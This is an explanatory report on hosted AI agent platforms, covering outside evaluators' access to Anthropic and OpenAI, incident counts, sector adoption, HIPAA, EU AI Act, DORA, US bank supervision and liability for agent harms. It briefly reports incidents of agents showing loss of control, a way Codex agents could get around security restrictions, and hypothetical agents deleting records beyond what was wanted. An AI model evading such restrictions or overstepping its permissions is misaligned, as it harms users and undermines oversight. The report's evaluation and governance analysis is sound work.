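If the provider shouldn't be the only judge of whether its agents are safe, outside evaluators need access inside the company. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit independent evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work with access similar to an employee's.

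CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms of METR's access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has a lower tier of access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. METR can't see customer data. This protects customers' privacy, but it also means the evaluators with the best access can't read the sessions in which customers' hosted agents succeed or fail.

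In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that a team of six can't audit a leading AI developer and will leave much unreviewed. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was much more positive, because companies rarely let outsiders in on such terms. Both can be right, since six evaluators may find serious faults where they look, but a clean report from them would be weak evidence about the areas they had no time to review.

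OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. As ITPro describes them, the assignments cover model behaviour, training and OpenAI's internal safeguards, but not the Agents API. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the scheme falls short of Altman's promise.

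By December, outsiders had delivered several reports, mostly under earlier and stricter terms. Fortune (2026) covered METR and Redwood's 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face attack. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's account of its own risks in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The longest investigation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

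| Published in 2026 | Subject | Limits on the work |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August | The Hugging Face attack | OpenAI confined it to events of 7–13 July |
| 20 October | Anthropic's account of misalignment risk | Based only on Anthropic's report; Anthropic could veto publication but removed nothing |
| 22 October | OpenAI's internal monitoring | Public summary only; the evaluators couldn't independently disclose redactions |
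| 5 November | The speed of AI research at Anthropic | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them because the details could help other developers go faster. Readers of a redacted report have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. This is an improvement because METR doesn't sell the product, but CNA notes that the developers still choose their reviewers.

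Outside review has produced some disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic credits testers from the American and British governments with materially improving the security of its systems.

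METR's planned review of Anthropic's hacking incidents would be more relevant to containment. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* confirms that this review is separate from the November report. It is unconfirmed whether METR had published the review by December, or whether anyone had published an external audit of a hosted agent platform by then. Strictly speaking, an audit compares a company with a written standard, and OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations.

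### Hosted and self-run agents compared

It is unclear whether anyone has measured whether hosted agents cause fewer incidents than agents that firms run themselves. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic included such a comparison in its August account of the 2026 incidents. California's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents at OpenAI that showed a loss of control, but an incident rate can't be calculated without the number of runs.

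Evidence about flaws in the hosted platforms is almost as thin. Pluto Security tested Anthropic's network controls and found that they worked. METR and Redwood identified a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents to get around security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. The Codex harness also runs the Agents API and Amazon's joint service with OpenAI, but whether the weakness affected either is unconfirmed.

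A simple count of incidents would be misleading even if the providers published one, because a provider that monitors its agents closely finds more of them. In this illustration, with invented figures, hosting halves the number of incidents:

| | 1,000 hosted agents | 1,000 self-run agents |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happen | 10 | 20 |
| Share that somebody notices | 80% | 30% |
| Incidents in the published count | 8 | 6 |

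A hosted platform could be twice as safe as in-house operation and still look worse in a comparison. It could also look safer than it is if firms put their harmless agents on hosted platforms and keep in-house the ones that move money. A fair study would match the agents by task and have the same reviewers read a random sample of sessions from both groups.

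## How do early adopters in low-risk work differ from regulated firms?

Judging by the customers that providers have named, most firms first used hosted agents for work that does little harm when it goes wrong, such as drafts, slides and proposed code changes that a person can throw away. Banks, insurers and hospitals want agents for some of the same tasks, but they also have to show where their data went, who approved an action and how they would operate without the supplier. Hosted platforms make some of these duties easy to meet, but other duties rule a platform out.

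### Work that a person can throw away

When it launched Claude Managed Agents in April 2026, Anthropic described what several customers were building. Five of them show the pattern:

| Customer | What the agent does | What it can reach | Where a person can reject the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notion (workspace software) | Writes code, websites and presentations | The task and the documents, meeting notes and data connected to it | In the workspace, before anyone uses the result |
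| Rakuten (internet services) | Makes spreadsheets, slides and apps for product, sales, marketing and finance staff | Slack and Teams; other systems unconfirmed | The employee who set the task gets the result back |
| Asana (project management) | Picks up tasks and drafts documents | Asana projects | At the draft stage (probable) |
| Sentry (error tracking) | Writes a patch for a bug that Sentry's own agent, Seer, has diagnosed | The code repository | In the pull request |
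| Atlassian (maker of Jira, a task tracker) | Does developer tasks that staff assign in Jira | Jira; other systems unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

In most of these cases, someone sees the result before it takes effect. If an engineer at a Sentry customer dislikes a patch, they can close the pull request and lose only the time they spent reading it.

Early adopters in low-risk work can profit from an agent that is often wrong, because its work is quick to check. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent attempts 100 patches and gets 30 wrong. Each patch would take an engineer two hours to write, but she can check one in 15 minutes by running the tests and reading a few changed lines. A lender's agent drafts 100 loan decisions and also gets 30 wrong. Each decision would also take two hours by hand, but checking one takes 90 minutes because the reviewer has to read the applicant's file.

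| | Patches | Loan decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Doing all 100 by hand | 200 hours | 200 hours |
| Checking the agent's 100 | 25 hours | 150 hours |
| Redoing the 30 it got wrong | 60 hours | 60 hours |
| Total with the agent | 85 hours | 210 hours |

The two agents are equally accurate, but one cuts the work by more than half and the other adds to it. The lender could save time by checking less, but then some of the 30 wrong decisions would reach applicants.

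The customers' claims about speed are testimonials, and most of them measure how quickly a firm built its agent. Rakuten put each specialist agent into use within about a week, and one Sentry engineer finished in weeks a job that the company had expected to take months. Notion's claim is about how quickly the work itself gets done. According to Anthropic, the Notion team said an early prototype cut about twelve hours of work to twenty minutes, but it is unclear whether the twenty minutes include the review. None of the testimonials includes the share of results that reviewers rejected, which would be more useful to a prospective customer than these figures.

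Some of the launch examples fit the pattern less well. Rakuten's agents also work for its finance staff. Vibecode, another launch customer, takes its users from a prompt to a deployed app, and Anthropic's description includes no review in between. Anthropic also mentions finance and legal agents that extract the important parts of documents. This work resembles drafting but is harder to check. A lawyer can judge the clauses an agent lists as risky, but she won't notice one it missed unless she reads the whole contract.

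### Regulated firms and what their agents do

OpenAI's Frontier had regulated customers from the start. Axios and *OpenAI announces Frontier, an AI agent platform for enterprises* (Goldman, 2026) both name State Farm, an insurer, and Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, among the first adopters. Neither report describes what the two firms' agents are allowed to do, where they run or who approves their actions. An agent that summarises claims for an adjuster and an agent that rejects claims would both fit the reports.

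OpenAI also claims that a global financial services firm got 90% more time back for its client-facing team. Axios' report doesn't name the firm, and without a starting figure, the percentage could mean minutes or days.

More is known about the tasks in Anthropic's finance products. On 5 May 2026 the company released ten agent templates for financial firms. Quartz (2026) lists pitchbooks (investment bankers' client presentations), credit memos, month-end accounts and the screening of KYC files, the records banks use to verify customers' identities. A bank can run a template in Claude Cowork or Claude Code, where it assists an analyst in real time, or on Claude Managed Agents. The choice mainly affects how the analyst reviews the work. When she works alongside the agent, she can correct a credit memo as it is being written, but a hosted agent may show it to her only when it is finished.

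On the hosted version, the agent does the orchestration and the bank provides the data and governance, according to The Next Web. Anthropic developed the agents with banks, asset managers and insurers, according to American Banker's *Anthropic launches bank-friendly AI agents, vendor alliances*. Nate Porter of the consultancy West Monroe told American Banker that the largest institutions can experiment more than a mid-sized bank can. So the early finance users may be unusual even among banks.

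FIS, which sells software to banks, is working with Anthropic to build an agent that gathers evidence on possible money laundering. Only TensorFeed, a little-known AI news site, names BMO and Amalgamated Bank as the banks helping to design it. The site also reports a promise to cut investigations from days to minutes. Anthropic reported in May that Rogo, which sells AI software to investors and bankers, was building an analyst agent with Anthropic's harness and a sandbox on Vercel to handle proprietary data securely. It is unconfirmed who approves either agent's work.

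Most of these finance agents also produce something for a person to read, such as a memo or a case file, so they differ less from Notion's or Sentry's agents than you might expect from the labels "low-risk" and "regulated". Regulated firms mostly have to add evidence about the data, the supplier and the reviewer.

How adoption differs by sector is unconfirmed. Providers choose which customers to publicise, so their customer lists can't show adoption rates, and a bank has more reason than a software firm to avoid being named in a launch post. According to Anthropic's guide for financial firms, most of them use several Claude products, so a bank that uses Claude may not use a hosted agent. It is also unconfirmed whether any hospital or government agency has used a hosted agent on patients' or citizens' records.

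### Health data and zero data retention

American hospitals face the plainest barrier. Under HIPAA, a hospital that lets another company handle patient records needs a business associate agreement with that company, in which the company accepts duties to protect them. Anthropic signs such agreements, but they don't cover Claude Managed Agents in any form. The table follows Anthropic's eligibility rules as of November 2026:

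| Arrangement | Zero data retention | HIPAA agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's own loop, calling the model directly | Yes, for eligible features and models | Yes, for eligible features |
| Claude Managed Agents, fully hosted | No | No |
| Claude Managed Agents, self-hosted sandbox | No (inferred) | No |
| Claude Managed Agents, self-hosted service | Yes, for eligible models | No |

Anthropic's rules on zero data retention don't mention self-hosted sandboxes. The "no" in the table is an inference, based on the fact that Anthropic stores transcripts even when the sandbox is self-hosted. The exception for the self-hosted service is recent and was not in the June edition of the rules.

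The HIPAA exclusion may end sooner than the one for zero data retention, which rules out stored sessions. HIPAA allows companies to store health data if they protect it properly, and Anthropic generally leaves beta features out of its HIPAA agreement. A hosted version could therefore become eligible after the beta, though Anthropic hasn't promised this.

Until then, a hospital that wants a Claude agent for patient records can write its own agent loop. Anthropic's agreement covers the model and its tools for running commands, editing files, keeping notes and searching the web. It excludes web fetching, code execution in Anthropic's containers, file storage and automatic compaction, so the hospital's engineers would have to write their own compaction.

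The hospital could also use Claude Code on its employees' own computers, which the agreement can cover under certain settings. According to Anthropic's help page on the agreement, it also covers "bypass permissions" mode, which lets Claude act with fewer approvals from the employee. But no version of the agreement covers a hosted agent that waits for approval before every MCP call. Eligibility determines only whether the contract applies, not how safe a setup is, and Anthropic leaves each organisation to decide whether the mode is wise. The agreement also excludes MCP servers and other connectors, so the hospital can't rely on it if the agent fetches patient records through them.

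OpenAI's Agents API doesn't qualify for zero data retention either, and it is unconfirmed whether OpenAI's health-data terms cover it. Zero data retention and health-data coverage are both unconfirmed for Google's Managed Agents API and for Amazon's joint service with OpenAI. Anthropic's HIPAA agreement excludes the version of its platform that it sells through AWS. For Claude on Amazon Bedrock and Google's Agent Platform, Anthropic refers customers to those companies' own terms.

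### The EU AI Act's duties on logs and oversight

The EU AI Act's strictest duties depend on what an AI system is used for, whatever the customer's industry. High-risk uses include judging people's creditworthiness, except to detect financial fraud, pricing their life or health insurance, and selecting job applicants. These duties are now due to apply from December 2027, so no hosted agent has had to meet them yet. But a bank that designs a credit agent today will probably still be running it then.

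| Duty for a high-risk use | What a hosted platform offers | What the customer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The system records events automatically (Article 12) | An event log of messages, tool calls and results | Record what happens inside scripts and in its own systems |
| The user organisation keeps the logs under its control for at least six months (Article 26) | Anthropic stores transcripts until the customer deletes them | Prevent early deletion, and export records that expire sooner |
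| People can understand, override and stop the system (Article 14) | Approval requests from Anthropic, customers' own functions on OpenAI's platform, and cancellation on both | Give reviewers enough information and time |
| Overseers have the competence, training and authority they need (Article 26) | Nothing | Choose and train them, and record who decided what |

Hosted platforms are well suited to keeping logs, but a firm with strict privacy rules might prefer the self-hosted service. The hosted version stores the transcript that satisfies the six-month rule, so the customer can't have zero data retention. With the self-hosted service, the customer can keep the transcript in its own database for six months while Anthropic keeps no copy of the requests, if the customer has the right contract and chooses a model that allows it.

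Human oversight is harder to get from a platform. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a design that helps overseers stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A platform accepts a loan officer's approval even if the officer hasn't read the file, so a bank could meet the platform's approval requirement and still violate the Act.

The bank may also have more duties than it expects. The Act distinguishes the organisation that uses a system from the AI Act provider, which develops it and puts it into service under its own name. A bank that builds a credit agent on a hosted platform for its own use is probably both. As the AI Act provider, it would have to document how the system works, including a harness that it can't inspect. Article 25 requires suppliers of components to agree in writing on the information and technical access they will give. The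 bank would also have to reassess the agent after a "substantial modification". If a change to the harness counted as one, the bank might not know that the change had been made.

### DORA: the right to audit and the plan to leave

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. Its strictest rules on technology suppliers concern "critical or important" functions, roughly those whose failure would seriously harm the firm's finances or interrupt its services. An agent that decides which payments a bank should hold probably supports such a function, while one that repairs software builds probably doesn't, because engineers can do that work by hand if the agent stops.

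For such a function, Article 30 requires a contract that gives the bank and its supervisor unrestricted rights to inspect and audit the supplier. A provider that stores many customers' transcripts can hardly let each bank's auditors search its servers, but the article allows the parties to agree on other forms of assurance where an audit would affect other clients' rights. An independent audit report could provide that assurance, but it is unconfirmed whether any hosted agent platform has one. METR's access to Anthropic is not a substitute, because METR's staff can't see customer data and don't answer to the banks.

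DORA also requires an exit plan, so that the bank can leave a supplier without disrupting its services. Moving to another platform means testing the agent again with another model, so a realistic plan for the agent that holds payments might be to have staff do the work for a few weeks. Article 30 requires the contract to guarantee an adequate transition period. OpenAI gave a year's notice before it closed the Assistants API, but a bank needs that guarantee before it signs. It is unconfirmed whether the standard terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Amazon include such a guarantee or the audit rights DORA requires.

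The self-hosted service makes part of the exit easier, but the bank still needs a plan for losing the supplier of its model. A self-hosted sandbox can also add paperwork, because a bank that rents the sandbox from Vercel, as Rogo does, has two suppliers to enter in the register that DORA requires.

### What American bank examiners ask

American banks have received more guidance than rules on agents. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three agencies issued in April 2026, describes how a bank should test the statistical models it relies on. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as too new, though the agencies expect a bank's own governance to cover them. Some of the advice is still useful for a bank with a hosted agent. Because a vendor may not share its code, the guidance recommends that banks compare the vendor's results with actual outcomes.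 A bank can do this for an agent by running old tasks with known outcomes every week.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, filled part of the gap in November. Its framework for examiners (OCC (2026)) covers generative and agentic AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence" after a presidential order. The main idea is that controls should grow with the consequences of failure. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* summarises the points on which a bank should expect questions, and most of them bear directly on a hosted agent:

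| What examiners may ask about | Fully hosted Claude Managed Agents |
|---|---|
| Sight of what a vendor-operated agent does | Event log, console and export to the bank's own monitoring |
| Records that allow the bank to reconstruct important actions | Tool calls and results, but perhaps not the full text the model received |
| Notice when the vendor changes the AI | The bank controls agent versions; notice of harness revisions unconfirmed |
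| Notice of incidents | Unconfirmed |
| Means to suspend the agent | Interruption, or withdrawal of its credentials |
| Means to reverse harmful actions | Only for files, settings and notes on the platform |

The second row could cause trouble in practice. *The Diligence Wall*, a newsletter on AI in finance, argues that a non-technical examiner should be able to reconstruct which prompt, model version, tool calls and data sources produced each output, and in what order. A hosted log contains much of this information, but a non-technical examiner may not be able to follow it.

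The framework creates no new requirements and the Federal Reserve's guidance isn't enforceable, but examiners still ask questions. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, cites unnamed people who said regulators were asking banks what limits they place on agents, whether people take part in key decisions, and how a bank would shut down an autonomous system. To answer the last question without relying on the provider, a bank with a hosted agent needs its own way to stop it, such as cancelling the agent's credentials.

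The rules on suppliers may soon become looser. American guidance from 2023 follows a supplier from planning and due diligence through the contract and monitoring to termination. In September 2026 four agencies proposed to replace it. National Law Review's *Banking Agencies Propose to Replace the 2023 Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that a supplier would need heightened oversight only if two conditions hold:

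- A failure or attack could cause a non-trivial breach of the law, material financial harm or significant disruption.
- There is a material likelihood of that outcome.

An agent that starts payments meets the first condition, while one that drafts meeting notes does not. How a bank treats the payment agent then depends on how likely an incident is, and nobody has published an incident rate for hosted agents. Two reasonable banks could therefore treat the same payment agent quite differently, and under the proposal, examiners would defer to both.

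Under the proposal, a bank would also oversee a subcontractor mainly through the supplier that hired it. A bank that bought Amazon's joint service with OpenAI would presumably rely on AWS to monitor OpenAI. Banks could accept a remaining risk where they have few alternatives, according to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026). This addresses a request from the American Fintech Council (2026) that regulators allow for how little banks can demand from dominant cloud and AI companies. If Anthropic won't promise notice of harness changes, the bank could record the gap and keep using the service. It would still be liable for what its suppliers do in regulated banking work, as Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains.

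The 2023 guidance remains in effect for now. Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) gives 16 December as the new deadline for comments. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes the OCC's expectation that banks "may consider expanding their use" of agentic AI to material financial decisions.

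### How low-risk work becomes high-risk

Sorting agents by industry overstates the risk of some and understates the risk of others. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. By the same logic, a bank's drafting agent may need less supervision than a software firm's agent that publishes code to thousands of users.

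An agent's risk can also change after its launch, often through a series of small and sensible steps. Suppose a European retailer sets up an agent for its personnel department:

1. The agent drafts job advertisements, and a manager edits them.
2. Somebody connects it to the folder of past applications so that it can learn which advertisements worked. It can now read thousands of people's personal data.
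3. A manager with 400 applications asks it to choose the best 20. Selecting applicants is a high-risk use under the EU AI Act.
4. A colleague gives it an email tool so that it can turn down the other 380. Nobody reviews the messages, and the retailer can't unsend them.

The retailer still uses the same platform and model, and may still list the agent as a writing assistant. But by the third step, the retailer may have become the provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act, because Article 25 covers organisations that change what a system is for.

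New data can have the same effect without any new task. Suppose a hospital's software team uses the hosted build agent to repair code, and nobody expects it to handle patient records. When a test fails, the agent opens the test's sample data, which contains patient records that a programmer copied from the live system years ago. Those records enter a transcript on Anthropic's servers, outside the hospital's HIPAA agreement. If the team works under a HIPAA-enabled account, Anthropic's software rejects requests that include ineligible features. But Anthropic advises customers to use a separate organisation for work that doesn't need HIPAA protection, and the team would have had good reason to follow that advice.

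An agent that can write code may extend its own abilities. One customer in Anthropic's launch post praises the platform because its agent can "code up any tool it needs on the fly" to search users' documents and correspondence. A list of approved tools then covers only part of what the agent can do. Limits on data, network access and credentials still hold, because they apply to any code the agent writes.

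The usual remedy is to approve an agent for a specific purpose and repeat the approval when the purpose changes. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) reports that a use approved for internal research may need another review before it reaches customers or affects decisions. An action outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. The law firm recommends boundaries that a bank can test. For example, a customer service agent might be allowed to answer questions about accounts and book appointments, but not to waive fees or issue refunds. The firm also recommends a formal change process for every increase in an agent's access or autonomy.

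An overly strict process would discourage the small trials that firms use to learn what an agent can do. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another bank regulator, has requested comments on how its examiners can tell unsafe adoption from controlled experimentation, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. A firm could easily defend a trial that used invented applications and gave the agent no email tool, but it would struggle to defend the retailer's third step, which involves real applicants.

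Numbered versions help with this on Claude Managed Agents, because a reviewer can compare the agent's current configuration with the approved one. The comparison would show the retailer's new email tool, but not that somebody had added 400 applications to a folder the agent could already read, or that the owner of a connected MCP server had added a tool.

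## Who is liable when a hosted agent causes harm?

Suppose a small European firm runs an online family-history service, and its hosted agent permanently deletes records that a user spent ten years collecting. She will probably claim against the firm, because she has never dealt with anyone else. The firm will want the provider to pay, because the provider was running the agent, but the providers' contracts make that unlikely. The user never signed those contracts, though, and new European rules may let her claim from the provider directly.

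### What the contracts leave to the customer

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for all activity under its account. The customer also has to judge whether outputs suit its purpose and whether a person should review them. If an agent deletes data, it does so under the customer's account, so the deletion presumably counts as the customer's activity even if the customer asked for something else. It is less clear whether a bug in Anthropic's harness would count. Courts often read an unclear clause against the company that drafted it, but under Anthropic's terms neither party counts as the drafter, which weakens a customer's argument for reading the clause that way.

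OpenAI is more explicit about agents, at least for dots, the always-on agents it launched in late September 2026. Its *Service terms* (2026) make the user responsible for the actions of "dots and related agentic features", for supervising them and for any purchases they make. The clause doesn't define "related agentic features", so it's unclear whether it covers the Agents API. This probably makes little difference, because OpenAI's general agreement already makes customers responsible for all activities under their accounts.

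Both companies promise to defend customers against certain claims that the service infringes somebody's intellectual property. Neither makes that promise for harm that an agent does through its actions. For other losses, both cap the amount a customer can recover:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the provider covers for the customer | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
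| Claims the customer covers for the provider | Those related to its inputs and data, or to forbidden uses | Those related to its application, its content or a breach of the agreement |
| Cap for an ordinary service | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees, but no cap for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Cap for a beta service | $1,000, or 12 months' fees if that is less | No liability |

The OpenAI column uses the May 2025 edition of the company's services agreement. A newer edition took effect on 1 January 2026. *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page on ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, describes the same 12-month cap in the newer edition and still lists the clause that excludes liability for beta services.

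Claude Managed Agents and OpenAI's Agents API are both in beta, so the last row matters most for now. Suppose the deletion affects 300 users and the firm pays each of them $200, or $60,000 in total. If the firm spends $15,000 a year with its provider, it could recover at most $15,000 under either company's ordinary terms. Under the beta terms in its *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic would owe at most $1,000, while OpenAI would owe nothing. Even the $1,000 is doubtful, because Anthropic lists lost data among the indirect losses it doesn't pay for, though the firm could argue that the cost of restoring the records is a direct loss.

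The firm might also have to pay if the user sues the provider instead. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the customer covers claims by outsiders that relate to its application, so OpenAI could require the firm to cover her claim. Anthropic could try the same on the grounds that the firm supplied the data, but its terms remove this protection to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic breaching the agreement or breaking the law.

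Large customers can sometimes get better terms. OpenAI's terms for American government agencies, approved on 30 April 2026, drop the customer's duty to cover such claims and lift the liability cap for fraud and for injury or death caused by negligence, but keep the beta exclusion. Federal agencies generally can't lawfully promise to cover another party's unlimited losses, so a private firm may not be able to negotiate the same terms.

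We have not confirmed how Google's and Amazon's current terms treat an agent's actions, or how low their liability caps are for preview services. A customer of either company should check those clauses before letting an agent delete anything.

### Did the terms change when providers began to run agents?

The main liability rules are older than hosted agent platforms. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which came before its services agreement, already made customers responsible for everything under their accounts and capped liability at 12 months' fees. That responsibility suited customers who wrote their own agent loop, but it also applies to customers of the Agents API, where OpenAI runs the loop.

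Anthropic's beta clause has hardly changed. In the *Service Specific Terms* (2025), beta services "are not suitable for production use", while in the current edition they "may not be suitable". Both editions have the same $1,000 limit. The current edition has sections on fine-tuning, marketplaces and several other services, but none on managed agents.

OpenAI added a clause about agents that confirms the customer is responsible. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Service Terms*, the section on dots appeared between 11 September and 17 October 2026. The tracker's summaries are written by machine and not checked by a person, but the section is in OpenAI's current terms. The timing suggests that OpenAI wrote it for the launch of dots rather than for the Agents API, which opened on 10 September.

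In June, OpenAI also added terms for software that customers install on their own systems. This software counts as part of the service, with the same disclaimers and liability limits. A customer that moves part of an agent onto its own machines therefore gains control over that part but no stronger claim against OpenAI.

### Why the firm can't blame the agent

The contracts divide losses between the firm and its provider, but they don't settle what either owes the user. The best-known case on that point is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that a passenger could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after the trip, and Air Canada refused to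 pay.

Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

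The family-history firm would do no better than the airline by arguing that its agent acted alone. But *Moffatt* is a small-claims decision that doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a false statement rather than an action. The airline was the only defendant, so the tribunal didn't consider whether a company in the airline's position could recover the money from a supplier.

California put a similar principle into law with AB 316, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. As enacted, the law bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. The wording covers both a provider and its customer.

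AB 316 removes one defence, but it doesn't make anybody automatically liable. The claimant still has to prove her case, usually by showing that the defendant was careless. The defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault. In a case about a hosted agent, the firm would probably blame the provider's harness, and the provider would probably blame the firm's instructions.

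### The EU's new rules on defective products

Under product liability law, a person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) extends this to software. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, through national laws that member states had to adopt by that date.

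Software counts as a product under the directive even when people use it as an online service. The wording probably covers a hosted harness, though a court would still have to confirm this. The firm may count as a manufacturer too if it sells the service under its own name, and the provider would then be the manufacturer of a defective component. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the user can claim the full amount from any of them.

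Only people can claim, and only for certain losses:

| Loss | Can the injured person claim? |
|---|---|
| Family records that she keeps as a hobby | Yes |
| Records that she also uses for paid research | No |
| A damaged laptop | Yes, unless she uses it only for work |
| Psychological harm that a doctor recognises | Yes |
| A bill that an agent paid twice | No, because it is a purely financial loss |
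| The firm's own business records | No, because the firm isn't a person |

The family-history user therefore has a claim, but she may recover nothing for the lost data if the firm can restore it from a backup at no cost to her. The company with the build agent wouldn't have this claim if the agent deleted its code, and would have to rely on its contract, which has a $1,000 cap.

The providers' contracts can't limit a claim under the directive, because a manufacturer can't exclude or restrict its liability to the injured person by contract. The $1,000 cap could still matter when the firm and the provider later argue about who should bear the cost.

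National law still mostly governs claims that depend on proving carelessness. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on such claims about AI. The user may also have a claim under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which requires the firm to protect personal data against accidental destruction. If the firm broke that duty and she suffered damage as a result, it is liable unless it proves it was in no way responsible.

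### A product that keeps changing

Traditional product law is based on the assumption that a manufacturer loses control of a product once it is sold. A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist at the time of sale. That defence makes sense for a kettle that the buyer has dropped, but a hosted harness never leaves the provider's servers.

Under the directive, a product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. If an update within that control causes the defect, the manufacturer can't escape liability by proving the product was safe when it first went on sale. Suppose the firm signs up in January, the provider revises the harness in March and the new version deletes the records in April. A court can judge the version that ran in April. The provider may also be liable if it fails to supply an update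 that the product needs to stay safe.

The directive prevents a court from finding a product defective merely because a better version came out later. A provider can therefore fix the harness right after the deletion without the fix alone proving that the earlier version was defective.

Under the directive, the provider also controls the self-hosted service because it can supply updates, even though the customer installs them. But the directive's introductory notes make an exception for an owner who doesn't install a safety update, so a firm that postpones one may have to bear the consequences itself.

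Products that entered the market before 9 December 2026 remain under the EU's 1985 directive, which didn't mention software and doesn't cover lost data. Claude Managed Agents and the Agents API both opened before that date. However, a large enough software update counts as a new product from the day the manufacturer makes it, so a major revision of the harness could bring an older platform under the new rules. It is unclear how large the revision would have to be, which may make it hard to settle when a platform entered the market.

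### One deletion, three causes

The outcome for the user and the firm depends on why the agent deleted the records. For example, if the firm had asked the agent to clean up its database, the deletion might have had one of three causes.

The first is a bad instruction. The firm tells the agent to remove "anything that looks like a duplicate", gives it a tool that deletes permanently, and requires no approval. The agent mistakes two cousins with the same name for one person, and the harness correctly passes on the deletion call. The user has a strong claim against the firm, which gave the agent more power than the job needed. Her claim against the provider is weaker, though she could argue that a reasonably safe model would have asked before deleting.

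In the second case, the instruction is sound and the harness fails. The agent calls a tool that deletes the 200 oldest entries, which the firm has checked and no longer needs. The harness crashes before it logs the result, and its replacement repeats the call. This deletes the next 200 entries, which are genuine records. The firm's database shows two requests and the event log only one, but this mismatch alone can't prove that the harness sent the second. The best evidence is in the provider's crash records. The provider could argue that the firm should have written a tool that named each entry to delete.

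The firm's contract claim would also be weak here. In its 2025 agreement, OpenAI promises that its services will work substantially as documented. That could help the firm if the documentation ruled out repeated calls, but the exclusion for beta services overrides it. Customers can also request a yearly report from OpenAI's independent security auditor, but OpenAI warns that beta services haven't had the same audits.

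The third possibility is that the permission check fails. The firm has put the deletion tool under Anthropic's `auto` policy, and the server allows a call it should have stopped. The user has to show that the check is defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. One wrong decision doesn't prove this, because any check that allows useful work will occasionally allow something harmful too. The most useful evidence would be the check's error rate, which the provider would have to supply. The firm's choice of policy is also questionable, since it could have required a person to approve permanent deletions.

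A provider's promises can help a claimant show what people were entitled to expect. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push*, OpenAI said at the launch of dots that permanently deleting data requires the user's explicit consent. If a dot deleted records without asking, that statement would be useful evidence in a product liability claim, even though OpenAI's terms make users responsible for what their dots do.

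| Cause | What the claimant has to prove | Who holds the main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bad instruction | A careful firm would have limited the agent more | The firm has its instructions, settings and backup records |
| Harness fault | The harness repeated the call, and the repeat deleted the records | The provider has the crash records and harness version, and the firm's database shows both requests |
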